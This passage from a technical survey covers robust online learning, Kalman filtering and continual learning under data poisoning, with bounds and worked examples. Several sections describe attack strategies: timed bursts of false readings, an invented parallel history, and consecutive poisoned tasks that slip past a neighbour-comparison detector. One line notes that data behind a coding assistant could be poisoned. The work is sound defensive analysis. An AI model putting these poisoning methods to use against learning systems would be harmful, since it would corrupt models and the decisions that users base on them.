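The learner's ordinary regret grows as √T, which is 100 when T = 10,000. Twenty corrupted rounds add less than this, but a thousand, or 10% of the stream, add far more. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round. As the stream grows, the √T part of that average shrinks toward zero, but the part from a fixed share of corrupted rounds remains. The reservoir filter's steady bias is one such permanent error.

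No method can remove the dependence on k, because van Erven and colleagues prove that an adversary can force an expected regret of at least DGk/4. In their construction, all gradients have the same length, and each points up or down at random. Among the first k rounds, either the upward or the downward gradients could be the corrupted ones. The learner cannot tell which, so whatever it does is wrong in one of the two cases. Clipping and filtering by size do not help here because no gradient is larger than the others.

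They find one exception, which applies when the outliers are the largest gradients in a random, independent stream. A learner can then tolerate a constant share of outliers and its average loss will still fall to zero. This result helps with faulty sensors and heavy-tailed data, but it does not cover an attacker who keeps false observations at an ordinary size.

The bound above needs a limit D on the parameters. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, remove that limit. To show the danger of doing so, they ran a standard learner for unlimited domains on the simple task of finding the value 1, and reversed 20 consecutive gradients out of 400. The learner's estimate moved away from the target exponentially fast. Reversing a gradient doesn't change its length, so clipping at the normal length would not have changed any of the 20.

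Their remedy is to clip the gradients and also add a penalty that discourages the parameters from growing. If the learner knows G, its regret is of the order

‖u‖G(√T + k),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the distance from the starting point to the comparison point u. They prove a matching lower bound in which the corrupted gradients are no longer than the clean ones are allowed to be. If the learner does not know G, the upper bound gains a further penalty proportional to (‖u‖² + G²)k. The number k can also stand for the total size of many small corruptions, so an attacker gains nothing in these bounds by making slight changes to every observation.

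Regret bounds are limited as a security guarantee because they concern totals. In the reservoir example, the errors during and after the burst of twenty add up to about 70 units, an average of 0.007 over 10,000 observations. A learner could therefore meet a strict regret target and still be 2.9 units off when someone relies on it. Doubling the burst to forty more than triples the total error, to about 240, because each additional false observation acts on an estimate that is already wrong.

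### Choosing the gain

The bounds so far compare the learner with a fixed target, but a constant gain is meant for a target that moves. *LEARN* (Barik, Krishna and Tan, 2024) allows for this movement with a redescending loss. For a bounded domain and strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), it proves a regret bound of order √(VT) + k, where V is the total distance the target moves. The method does not require k as an input.

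However, the constants in this analysis can be very large. One is 1 + b·exp(B/a), where a and b are settings of the loss and B is an upper limit on the original loss. If a and b are both 1, an honest reading 6 units from the estimate has a squared-error loss of 18, so B must be at least 18 and the constant at least 65 million. The lock-out problem also recurs, because the learner would give that reading almost no weight.

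The choice of gain itself is the subject of Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*. They study clipped gradient descent when the target drifts a total distance Φ and an attacker corrupts Λ observations, choosing them as the stream arrives. The learning rate is proportional to T^(−α), so a larger α means a smaller gain. When the noise has light tails, the main terms of their regret bound grow as

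T^α Φ + T^(1 − α/2) + T^(α/2) Λ.

The first term comes from drift, the second from ordinary noise and the third from corruption. For T = 10,000, raising α from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the gain from about 0.01 to 0.002, ignoring constants. This cuts the noise term from 1,000 to 464, but raises the multiplier on drift from 100 to 464 and the multiplier on corruption from 10 to 22.

At α = 2/3, the average error tends to zero if the drift grows more slowly than T^(1/3) and the number of corrupted observations grows more slowly than T^(2/3). For heavy-tailed noise, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy's theorem with α = 1/2 allows only T^(1/4) corrupted observations, or about ten in 10,000. Neither result covers a constant share of corrupted observations. They also prove that if an attacker chooses which observations to corrupt, the regret is at least of order ΛD, so the parameters must lie in a bounded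 set.

As a worst case for a gain that shrinks towards zero, they also give a stream with no corruption and very little drift on which a learning rate of 1/(t + 1) produces a regret of at least T/3.

A smaller gain makes the corruption term larger, even though each false observation then moves the estimate less. In the reservoir filter, one isolated false observation moves the estimate by 1.5K, and the error then fades at a rate of about 0.87K per observation. The total error over time is the first divided by the second, about 1.73, whatever the gain. A lower gain spreads the same total error over a longer period but reduces the peak, as the next table shows for a reservoir whose level drifts at the usual rate.

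| Gain | Typical error without an attack | Shift from a burst of 20 | Observations needed to cover half of a one-unit jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 9.0 | 3 |
| 0.095 | 0.31 | 2.9 | 9 |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 83 |

The typical errors do not include the small effect of clipping. Lowering the gain from 0.095 to 0.03 cuts the effect of the burst by two thirds and raises the everyday error by about a third. At 0.01, the filter follows the reservoir so poorly that its everyday error is more than twice the shift the attack causes. The attacker can also respond with a longer burst, since the number of false observations needed to reach a given error rises in proportion to the filter's memory.

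Filter designers faced the same conflict before anyone was thinking about poisoning. Ruckdeschel describes tracking real changes and damping false observations as "somewhat conflicting goals". In simulations for *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012), a filter built to track jumps followed them almost immediately, while the ordinary filter lagged. Another filter, built to resist isolated spikes, ignored those that misled the ordinary one. Ruckdeschel's hybrid handles both kinds of disturbance, but with a delay. If an attacker kept sending consistent false readings for longer than the delay, they would look like a real jump.

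In 10,000-step runs by Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, the α with the lowest regret fell as either drift or corruption increased. This points towards a higher gain when conditions are bad, but the result also concerns total error. An operator who fears a wrong estimate at one critical moment still has a reason to lower the gain. If the concern is error accumulated over months, lowering the gain would weaken tracking and give little protection.

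## What can be guaranteed if the attacker gets random moments in the stream?

The burst of twenty false readings depended on the attacker's control of timing. If the corrupted observations are chosen at random and the attacker can only coordinate their values, such a run almost never happens. Even when 40% of observations are corrupted, the probability that a given twenty consecutive observations are all false is about one in 90 million.

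An operator can partly create this situation by shuffling each day's observations before training on them. Their order is then random within the day, though the attacker still determines what share of them is false. Shuffling doesn't protect a system that updates on each observation as it arrives.

### Competing with an oracle

*Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) proves guarantees for this case. In its model, the attacker gains control of each observation independently with probability ε, where ε is below one half. The attacker knows the whole history of the state and every genuine observation, including later ones, and can replace the controlled observations with anything. The defender knows the system's dynamics and noise levels but not which observations are false. An earlier guarantee (Schick and Mitter, 1994) required the defender to know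 the distribution of the false values and held only as their share approached zero.

Even with clean data, the state can't be estimated exactly, because it keeps moving and each step brings only one noisy observation. Chen and colleagues therefore compare their method with an oracle, an ideal estimator run with all the false observations identified and removed. Their first oracle is a Kalman smoother, which estimates each past state from later observations as well as earlier ones.

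Matching a filter that knows which readings are false is a demanding standard. If the reservoir filter knew this and skipped those readings, its typical error would rise from 0.31 to only about 0.32 with 10% false readings, and to about 0.36 with 40%. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from not knowing which readings are false, rather than from losing them.

To make the comparison, they score a proposed history of the state. For the reservoir, a history z₁, …, z_T has the score

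L(z) = (1/T) · [Σ (yₜ − zₜ)²/r + Σ (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)²/q],

plus a small term for the starting level. The first sum covers only the clean observations and penalises a poor fit to them. The second penalises implausibly fast drift. The oracle's history has the lowest possible score, and the excess risk of any other history is the amount by which its score is higher.

Theorem 1.1 concerns a method that sees the whole stream before producing its estimates. For a state of d numbers and observations of ℓ numbers each, its excess risk is, with high probability, at most

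C · ε log(1/ε) · [ℓ + d(q/r) log log T],

plus a term that vanishes as the stream gets longer. The length of the stream hardly matters, because log log T rises only from 2.2 to 3.0 as T grows from ten thousand to a billion. The ratio q/r matters more. When the state drifts quickly and the sensor is precise, neighbouring observations are a poor substitute for one that the attacker has replaced. Chen and colleagues show that no method can avoid some dependence on this ratio or on the number of dimensions.

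The bound is hard to turn into a practical figure because C depends on the system and the theorem gives no value for it. For the reservoir with 10% false readings and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.24C, while the oracle's score is about 0.9. If C were 1, the method's history could differ from the oracle's by about half a unit at a typical clean moment. The simple clipped filter had a bias of only 0.19 with the same share of false readings, so the theorem does not show that the new method would do better there.

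The theorem from Chen and colleagues is more general than the clipped filter's figure, which comes from a calculation for one simple system. They note that filters built on Huber's loss lacked strong theoretical guarantees. Their theorem covers every coordinated choice of values and every linear system that meets two standard conditions. Observability means that enough clean observations in a row determine the whole state, and uniform stability means that a disturbance to the state may persist but cannot grow without limit. If disturbances can grow exponentially, even the oracle loses track of the state once the share of false observations passes a critical value.

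The method tolerates any share of corrupted readings below one half. As with the batch estimates, no method can tolerate more, because an attacker with half the readings can report the level of a second, simulated reservoir that looks just as real.

### Why discarding large observations is not enough

A much simpler defence is to fix a plausible range in advance and discard everything outside it. This works if the system is strictly stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away.

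Suppose the reservoir has an overflow and a feed that together remove a tenth of any deviation from its normal level every hour. With the usual drift, the level stays within about half a unit of normal 95% of the time, however long the filter runs. A fixed limit a few units wide would accept nearly every genuine reading and keep any false reading it accepted close to normal.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related rule. It estimates the state from only the latest h observations and, if the estimate exceeds a limit, replaces it with the long-run average. The chance that at least one of those h observations is false is at most hε. When that happens, the limit bounds the damage. Otherwise, the estimate is nearly what the ordinary filter would give on clean data. The mean squared difference between the two estimates is at most of order (ε log(1/ε))^(1/3). This bound is weak, since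 cutting the share of false observations from 1% to 0.1% only about halves it, but the researchers say it would be easy to improve.

The original reservoir follows a random walk, so it has no normal level to return to. Its level is typically about 10 units from where it started after 10,000 hours, and about 100 units after a million hours. A fixed limit must allow for these genuine changes, so it might be 20 units for the shorter stream and 200 for the longer one. If the level is near its starting point, an attacker with 10% of the readings can report values just inside the limit and hold the ordinary filter's estimate 2 units too high in the shorter stream and 20 in the longer one. The squared error therefore grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

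Centring the limit on the filter's own prediction would let the limit follow the level, but that is the hard-rejection rule from the previous section, which an attacker can use to lock out honest data.

### How the method identifies false observations

Chen and colleagues instead look for an explanation of the whole stream at once. An explanation consists of a history of the state and a label for each observation, "clean" or "false". It must satisfy four conditions:

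1. The share of observations labelled false is no more than slightly above ε.
2. The history follows the known dynamics, with a plausible amount of drift at each step.
3. Every observation labelled clean matches the history, apart from a plausible amount of noise.
4. In every window of a certain length, the observations labelled clean still determine the state about as well as a random selection of the same size would.

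Among the explanations that meet these conditions, the method looks for the one with the lowest score.

The true explanation meets all four conditions with high probability. If it and any other acceptable explanation each label a share ε of the observations as false, at least a share 1 − 2ε is clean under both, which is 80% for ε = 10% and 20% for ε = 40%. Both histories have to fit these shared observations, so they cannot be far apart. The guaranteed overlap falls to zero at ε = 50%.

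The fourth condition relies on random timing. Suppose a sensor reports ten quantities in rotation, one per step. An attacker who could choose the moments could falsify every report of one quantity by controlling only a tenth of the observations. If that tenth were chosen at random, about nine tenths of the reports on each quantity would remain genuine.

Some parts of the state may still be hard to determine within a single window, for example if their effect on the observations fades quickly. Chen and colleagues prove that errors in those parts also fade, so information from earlier windows can supply what the current one lacks. The squared error at least halves from one window to the next, apart from a limited amount of new noise.

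Checking every set of labels is impossible. If 100 of 1,000 observations are false, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose which ones. Sum-of-squares programming replaces this search with a convex problem. The computer looks for a table of averages, rather than a single explanation. The table covers products of up to four unknowns and must plausibly describe a random draw from the acceptable explanations. The main requirement is that the average of a squared quantity cannot be negative, which gives the method its name. The table may not describe any real distribution, but Chen and colleagues prove that the average history in it is accurate enough for their theorem.

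The computing time grows as a power of the stream's length, which counts as efficient in theory but not in practice. For 1,000 readings of the reservoir, there are 4,000 unknowns (the level, drift, noise and label at each step), and the table has more than ten trillion entries if written out directly. A clever implementation could exploit the problem's structure, but the paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

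A filter also has to produce each estimate before later observations arrive. Theorem 1.2 covers this case with a method that has two stages:

1. Run the sum-of-squares program on all the observations so far. This gives a band that contains the true history with high probability.
2. Replace any observation that lies too far from the band's centre with the value at the centre, and run an ordinary Kalman filter on the result.

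The second stage is a kind of hard rejection, but its limit is set around a reconstruction of the whole history instead of the filter's latest estimate. An attacker therefore cannot shift the limit step by step, and genuine observations stay within it with high probability. The false observations that remain have bounded errors, and their effect on the Kalman filter's estimate gradually fades.

The average squared error of the next-step prediction exceeds that of a Kalman filter running on entirely genuine data by at most about ε times a power of log T, ignoring constants. In the reservoir, the band would have to extend about 4 units on each side to accept every genuine reading in a stream of 10,000, even if its centre were exactly right. If 10% of readings were false and lay just inside the upper edge, they could then hold the estimate 0.4 units too high. This is again worse than simple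 clipping, and the method has to re-solve the huge program at every step.

Clipping leaves little room for improvement in this one-dimensional case. An attacker who controls 10% of the readings can make two constant levels 0.28 units apart produce exactly the same distribution of readings, so no method can guarantee a bias below 0.14, and clipping keeps it to 0.19. Clipping falls much further short of the best possible result when observations have inputs.

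### A limit on every convex loss

In a second paper, *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, the same four researchers (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) consider a learner that receives an input x, predicts the output, and then sees an output that is false with probability ε. The genuine outputs follow a fixed linear rule plus noise with standard deviation σ. An adversary may choose each input based on everything that has happened so far, but chance decides afterwards whether the output can be falsified. The learner's score is its squared error against the true rule, not against the false outputs.

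Their Theorem 1.5 gives a method whose average squared error is at most of the order of

σ²ε² log(1/ε),

plus terms that vanish as the stream grows. Ignoring constants, this is a typical error of 0.15σ at ε = 10%. No method can do better than the order of εσ. The main term does not depend on R, the range of the true predictions, so a few inputs with very large outputs do not worsen it. The vanishing terms do depend on R, however, and the slowest of them shrinks only as T^(−1/6), so a stream has to become a million times longer to reduce it tenfold. The rule also has to stay fixed, so the theorem does not cover drift.

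No convex loss, including Huber's, can match this result in general. Theorem 1.7 shows that for every convex loss there is a problem in which the minimiser's average squared error is at least of order ε³Rσ, which grows with R.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose that the true slope is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all inputs equal 1, but one in 10,000 equals 100. The attacker controls a random 10% of the outputs and reports 101 whenever the input is 1, leaving the rare inputs alone. At Huber's threshold of 1.5, the pulls on the slope, averaged over all observations, are as follows:

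- The false outputs pull upwards with a strength of 0.15.
- The rare inputs pull downwards with a strength of at most 0.0001 × 100 × 1.5, or 0.015.
- The genuine outputs at ordinary inputs have to supply the remaining 0.135, which they do once the slope has risen to about 0.17.

A slope error of 0.17 is harmless when the input is 1, but it makes the prediction wrong by 17 units when the input is 100, even though the attacker never falsified an output there. The genuine outputs at these rare inputs differ greatly from the predictions, but clipping limits their influence on the slope, as it does for any large residual.

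Squared error would let those observations correct the slope, because a residual of 17 would pull about eleven times as hard as a clipped one, but it would also put no limit on the pull of the false outputs. The same conflict arises with every convex loss, because a larger residual never pulls less than a smaller one. A false output placed further out than any genuine one therefore pulls at least as hard as any genuine one, and there are many more false outputs than rare inputs.

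In the example, the rare inputs contribute 0.03 to the average squared error, about as much as the ordinary ones. If the rare inputs instead have a value of 1,000 and occur once in 100,000 observations, they contribute 0.3.

The theorem does not apply to redescending losses, because they are not convex, but they do no better here against a careful attacker. False outputs about two units above the fitted line would raise the slope fitted with Tukey's biweight by about 0.2. The rare observations would then have residuals of about 20, far beyond the biweight's cutoff, so they would have no influence.

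Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by controlling which observations a fit may discount. Their basic method alternates between giving low weights to the observations that fit worst and refitting the line by weighted least squares. The weights must preserve about 1 − ε of the spread of the inputs in every direction. In the example, the rare inputs make up half of the total squared input, so the method cannot discard them. A random attack cannot remove many of them either, if the data include enough of them.

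The alternating version works when less than one third of the outputs are false. At one third, it can settle on a line that fits all the false outputs and half of the genuine ones. For larger shares, up to one half, the researchers again use sum-of-squares programming. To make predictions online, the learner keeps its current rule until a robust fit to recent data differs enough from it.

The lower bound matters when the data include rare inputs that strongly influence the fit and the range of predictions, R, is at least σ/ε, which is ten times the noise when the attacker's share is 10%. If the inputs are spread more evenly, as in a Gaussian distribution, Huber regression can reach the best possible error, of order σ²ε², according to results by Chinot that Chen and colleagues discuss. The bound also doesn't matter in the reservoir problem, where every input is effectively 1.

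It probably also matters little for yes-or-no feedback. If users accept a suggestion 20% of the time, the response has a standard deviation of 0.4, and an acceptance probability can vary by at most 1, so the range is only 2.5 times the noise. A system that predicts quantities with a wide range and small errors is more exposed. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm, where some actions require far more torque than others.

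They also extend their method to a learner that chooses one of K actions and sees only the result of that action, citing click fraud in online advertising as a motivation. The average loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of σε√(K log(1/ε)), plus vanishing terms. All these results require genuine inputs and random timing, and they prove that no method can match them if the attacker controls either the inputs or the timing.

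### Learning the dynamics of a system

The Kalman filter requires a model of how the system behaves. Two papers from 2026 study whether a defender can learn that model from a single run that an attacker has disturbed.

Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, study systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Aφ(xₜ) + wₜ,

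where φ is a known list of functions of the state and A is an unknown matrix. The observer sees every state exactly. At each step, the attacker gets a chance to act with probability p, which is below one half, and can then choose the disturbance w in the light of everything so far. At all other times w is zero.

These attacks change the system, not its measurements. If an attacker secretly opens a valve, for example, the reservoir falls and the gauge shows the new level correctly. Each attack therefore spoils one transition from a state to the next, and most transitions follow the true rule exactly. Minimising the absolute errors recovers A exactly, with high probability, once the run is long enough.

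Kim and Lavaei prove that the error of the Huber estimate is at most proportional to its threshold, μ. Huber's loss divided by μ differs from the absolute error by at most μ/2 per observation. An estimate of A that is off by a distance Δ raises the average absolute error by at least cΔ, where c is a constant that depends on the system. The Huber estimate can therefore be off by at most μ/(2c).

The bound is proportional to 1/(p(1 − 2p)), where p is the attack probability, so it is much weaker when p is close to 0 or 50%. This factor is 8 when p is 25%, 12.5 at 40% and 102 at 49%. It is also 102 at 1%, because only attacks disturb the system in this model, and little can be learned about the dynamics of a system that stays at rest.

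A smaller threshold gives a smaller error under attack, but ordinary noise requires a larger one. In a separate theorem, Kim and Lavaei show that with independent, zero-mean noise and no attacks, the Huber estimate's error falls as 1/√T, as with least squares. The result requires the noise to fall within μ/2 of zero reasonably often and, for nonlinear systems, to be symmetric. They recommend the smallest threshold for which the noise falls within that range often enough. Neither theorem covers ordinary noise and attacks together, which is the usual case in practice.

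The estimators were tested on a simulated system with three state variables and eleven candidate functions, using 2,500 steps and a threshold of 0.1. In one version, every step had random noise between −0.2 and 0.2. In the other, attacks occurred with probability 40%. Their average push was 0.2, and their size depended on the current state.

| Estimator | Ordinary noise | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Error falls as 1/√T | Simulated path diverges from the true one |
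| Absolute error | Simulated path fails to settle | Exact recovery from about 100 steps |
| Huber | Error falls as 1/√T | Small constant error, stable path |

Only the Huber estimate gave a usable model in both versions. But these results come from one system and one kind of attack, which followed a fixed random rule not designed to exploit the estimator.

False measurements are harder to handle because each one spoils two transitions, as the output of one and the input of the next. As an input, it can also have leverage. If 10% of measurements are false at random, 19% of transitions are affected, and if 30% are false, more than half are affected.

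*RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) addresses this problem for linear systems, where the next state is A times the current one plus Gaussian noise. The observer sees the state directly, except at s of the T moments, when the attacker can report anything. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi describe their result as the first of its kind for a single run. They fit A together with an unknown correction for each transition, using a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. This is closely related to Huber's method, since Kim and Lavaei show that Huber's loss is equivalent to least squares with a penalised correction for each residual.

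If A has k nonzero entries and the state has n variables, the total error in A is at most of the order of

√(k/T) + √(ns/T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first part comes from ordinary noise and disappears as the run gets longer. The second remains if the attacker controls a constant share of the measurements. With three variables, nine nonzero entries and 10,000 steps, the first part is 0.03. The second is 0.17 when 1% of the measurements are false and 0.55 when 10% are, so the guarantee is useful mainly for small shares. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi consider the rate close to optimal for estimating A and the corruptions together, but not for estimating A alone.

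The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the corrupted moments are chosen independently of the data, although the false values may depend on the clean observations. An attacker can therefore plan a burst in advance, but can't wait for a moment when the system is vulnerable. A burst is also less useful here than against a filter, because A stays fixed and the estimate gives every part of the run equal weight. The second assumption is strict stability, which is needed because the estimator first removes transitions with measurements above a fixed limit. As in the leaking reservoir, such a limit is safe only if the state stays near its normal level.

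The table compares the guarantees, with ε for the share of false observations and constants and logarithmic factors omitted.

| Result | What the attacker corrupts | Who picks the moments | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | Measurements of a moving state | Chance, with probability below one half | Excess over the oracle of order ε, for known linear dynamics |
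| Chen and colleagues, regression | Outputs, but not inputs | Chance, with probability below one half | Average squared error of order σ²ε² for their method, but at least ε³Rσ in some cases for any convex loss |
| Kim and Lavaei | The system itself, with exact measurements | Chance, with probability below one half | Error in the dynamics proportional to Huber's threshold, without ordinary noise |
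| Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi | Measurements of the state | The attacker or chance, without regard to the data | Error in the dynamics of order √(k/T) + √(nε), for strictly stable linear systems |

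## What if the attacker also chooses the moments?

The guarantees in the previous section hold because chance decides which observations the attacker can corrupt. Chen and colleagues show that if the attacker picks the moments, no method can match those guarantees, even with unlimited computing power.

### An invented history

Their argument uses a random walk like the reservoir's level, but one that drifts faster, with a process variance and a measurement variance of 1. Suppose that the stream has 10,000 observations and that the attacker may corrupt 1% of them, or 100. The attack has three steps:

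1. Leave the first 9,800 observations alone.
2. Starting from the true state at that point, simulate a second random walk for the remaining 200 steps, with the same process variance as the real one.
3. Choose 100 of the last 200 observations at random and replace each with a measurement of the invented walk, including ordinary measurement noise.

The defender now has 200 observations, half of which follow one walk and half another. Both walks start from the same place, drift at a normal speed and have normal noise around them. Nothing in the data shows which one is real, so a method that picks one of them will be wrong half the time.

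After 200 steps, the two walks are typically √(2 × 200), or 20 units, apart. A cautious defender could report the midpoint, which would be off by about 10 units at the end and about 7 over the whole stretch, compared with a typical error of 0.8 for the ordinary Kalman filter on clean data in this system.

The unavoidable mean squared error, averaged over the whole stream, is of order ε²T, where ε is the corrupted share and T is the length of the stream. For the midpoint, this error is about 1 in this example and about 100 in a stream of a million observations with the same 1% corrupted. When the moments are random, the guaranteed excess grows only as log log T.

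The attacker needs to know only the state at the start of the stretch and the system's usual noise levels, so they can attack a live stream without seeing any later honest observations.

The invented walk can stray further when the real state drifts faster. The reservoir's process variance is only 0.01, so after 200 hours the real and invented levels would typically be 2 units apart, and their midpoint 1 unit from the real one. A plain burst of 100 false readings pushes the clipped filter's estimate much further off, by about 14 units. A method that examined the whole stretch at once could rule out such a climb, because the reservoir normally drifts by only about 1 unit in 100 hours. But this defence assumes that the real level never jumps.

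The ambiguity also ends when the attack does. Once the attacker has used all 100 observations, every new one follows the real walk. Because the two walks are 20 units apart, a single honest observation is normally enough to show which is real. The defender can then correct the record of the last 200 steps, but not any decisions already based on it.

### Rare inputs and corrupted inputs

Regression is more exposed, because data on one kind of input may be scarce. Chen and colleagues give a simple example in their regression paper. Suppose that 99% of inputs are 0 and 1% are 1, and that the true slope is either 10 or −10. An output at input 0 is pure noise, so only the rare inputs carry information about the slope. An attacker who can choose which 1% of outputs to corrupt can corrupt all the informative ones, and the defender then can't tell the two slopes apart.

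The safest guess is a slope of zero, which is wrong by 10 units on 1% of inputs and so has an average squared error of 1. Proposition 1.3 gives a general lower bound on the error of order εR², where R is the range of the true predictions. If the moments were instead chosen at random and the noise had standard deviation 1, the method's error would approach the order of 0.0005, ignoring constants.

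Proposition 1.4 gives the same bound when the moments are random but the attacker can rewrite inputs as well as outputs. In the example, the attacker receives a random 1% of the pairs, nearly all with input 0, changes those inputs to 1 and gives them outputs that fit the opposite slope. About half of the observations at input 1 then support a slope of 10, and the other half support −10.

Controlling the inputs is as useful to an attacker as controlling the timing, because any observation can be made into one about the rare subject. Shuffling the data before training does not help. An attacker who uses a coding assistant has this kind of control, but can usually only add data, not overwrite other people's. But matching the number of honest responses about one obscure library is enough to create the same ambiguity.

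### Learning one task at a time

Some models learn from a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and cannot go back to the old ones. Researchers call this continual learning. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that limit how far each new task can move the model. After task t, the new weights wₜ are the w that minimises

(average loss on task t) + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁).

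The matrix Hₜ (unrelated to the filter's observation matrix) sets the penalty for moving away from the previous weights. A larger Hₜ better protects what the model has already learned but makes it adapt more slowly.

This is close to a Kalman update. If each task supplies a single number yₜ and the loss is half the squared error, the rule becomes

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − wₜ₋₁) / (1 + Hₜ),

so the gain is 1/(1 + Hₜ). The Kalman gain P/(P + r) is the same number when Hₜ = r/P. For the reservoir filter, Hₜ would be about 9.5. A constant Hₜ gives a constant gain, and an Hₜ that rises by 1 with every task gives a running average. Hu and Duan's standard choice is of the second kind, as it treats the correct weights as fixed. It is equivalent to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known method for preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks.

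Attacks can be classified in three ways. The attacker may poison a constant share of the tasks, or only a fixed number however long the stream gets. A budget M limits the expected total squared change to one task's data, and an attack is bounded if M grows more slowly than the number of tasks T. An attack is shifted if it moves the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if it only adds zero-mean noise.

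| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | Bounded | Yes | Convergence not guaranteed |
| Constant share | Unbounded | Either | Convergence not guaranteed |
| Constant share | Bounded | No | Converges, and faster with their defence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Either | Converges with their detection method |

Convergence here means that the error shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate. In the theory, all tasks come from the same distribution, so there is no drift to track.

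### What the impossibility theorem covers

The first two rows of the table come from Theorem 3.1, which shows that on some problems no learner of this kind can guarantee convergence. The proof uses only the one-number example. Suppose the attacker adds a constant Δ to every yₜ. If the gains shrink so fast that the influence of the learner's starting point never vanishes, the learner fails even without an attack. Otherwise, its estimate settles at the true value plus Δ.

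In non-shifted attacks, the attacker adds independent noise to every task, with variance at least of order T. The variance of the average of T such values does not shrink as T grows, and no other choice of gains does better.

In both cases, the attacker poisons every task. This makes the first result unsurprising, because a stream in which every value is too high by Δ looks exactly like an honest stream with a higher true value. The theorem also shows only that bad problems exist, and its proof constructs them using squared loss. The general update rule allows any loss, including Huber's, but the proof does not cover that case.

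The next table fills part of this gap with original calculations. They assume T = 10,000 tasks that each supply one number with unit noise, and an attacker who poisons a random 10% of them. The noise attack has a standard deviation of 100, so its variance equals T.

| Estimate | Error when the attacker adds 100 | Typical error when the attacker adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 0.32 |
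| Huber estimate, threshold 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.012 |

With a million tasks and proportionately larger noise, the average would still have a typical error of 0.32 under the noise attack, while the Huber estimate's would fall to about 0.001. So a robust loss restores convergence against zero-mean noise of this kind when the attacker poisons a small share of the tasks. If every task carried Gaussian noise of that size, no choice of loss function would help.

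The Huber estimate does not converge against shifted attacks either, and no other method can if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks. But an error of 0.19 is much less serious than an error of 10. According to Hu and Duan's abstract, "no defense succeeds" when the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks with shifts or unbounded noise. The theorem supports this only if success means driving the error to zero, and it doesn't show how large the remaining error must be when the share is small.

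Their explanation of the shifted case does apply more widely: a consistent false change can be statistically identical to a real one.

### Comparing neighbouring tasks

When the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. The obvious test is whether a task moves the weights unusually far. Hu and Duan point out that a large move may come from a false task pulling a good model away or from an honest task pulling a corrupted model back. The same ambiguity let an attacker lock honest readings out of the hard-rejection filter.

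Their remedy, task-to-task verification, combines the last two updates so that the older state of the model cancels out. In the one-number example, with gains Kₜ₋₁ and Kₜ, the combination is

(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)/Kₜ − (1 − Kₜ₋₁)(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)/Kₜ₋₁ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁.

The detection score is the size of this quantity, which here is the difference between neighbouring observations. Earlier attacks that moved the model do not affect the score. If the score is too high, the learner discards both tasks and restores the weights it had before them, because the score does not identify which task is false.

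Theorem 4.4 bounds the error of linear regression when the attacker can falsify outputs but not inputs. If the attacker poisons k tasks, the mean squared error is at most of order k²/(δT), where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. In the one-number example with unit noise, T = 10,000, k = 10 and δ = 5%, the bound allows a typical error of 0.45, compared with 0.01 without an attack.

The bound is loose partly because it assumes so little about the noise. The detection threshold in this example is a difference of about 632 standard deviations. Hu and Duan also derive a much tighter threshold for noise without heavy tails. A threshold of about 6.5 standard deviations would be enough for exactly Gaussian noise.

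Comparing neighbours has a weakness that matters when the attacker chooses the timing. If several consecutive tasks carry the same shift, the score is high only at the start and end of the run. Suppose that tasks 101, 102 and 103 all have a large shift of the same size. In the one-number case, the published algorithm would respond as follows:

1. Task 101 differs from task 100, so the learner discards both.
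2. Only one earlier model remains in memory, so the learner accepts task 102 without a check.
3. Task 103 matches task 102, so the learner accepts it too.
4. Task 104 is honest and differs from task 103. The learner discards both and returns to the model that it had after task 102, which is false.

One poisoned task therefore remains in the model, however large its shift. The proof of Theorem 4.4 treats each poisoned task's effect on the score separately, so the theorem's bound should be read as covering isolated attacks, not those that cancel each other out. An operator could close this particular gap by comparing each task with several earlier ones, but this would require storing more models.

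### Noise that pushes in no direction

Hu and Duan's other defence applies when the attacker can poison every task, but only with bounded, zero-mean noise. This noise can slow learning but cannot steer the model towards a chosen answer. It slows learning most when the attacker concentrates it where the data provide the least information about the weights.

The defence chooses Hₜ by solving a game in which the attacker always makes the most damaging choice. To avoid leaving an especially weak spot, it reduces the model's response in the most sensitive directions until they are equally sensitive. Under the standard EWC penalty, the attack adds error of order M/(Tg), where g measures the information that one task supplies in the weakest direction. If g is a hundred times smaller, the damage is a hundred times larger. The new defence replaces g with a kind of average over the sensitive directions.

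With either penalty, the attack's effect falls as 1/T if M stays constant, so the improvement makes the error smaller but doesn't make it fall at a faster rate. The proof covers a special case in which the set of sensitive directions is fixed.

### The experiments

Hu and Duan tested their defences on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shuffled each collection's 50,000 training images and divided them into 100 tasks of 500. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and only a final linear layer learned from the tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

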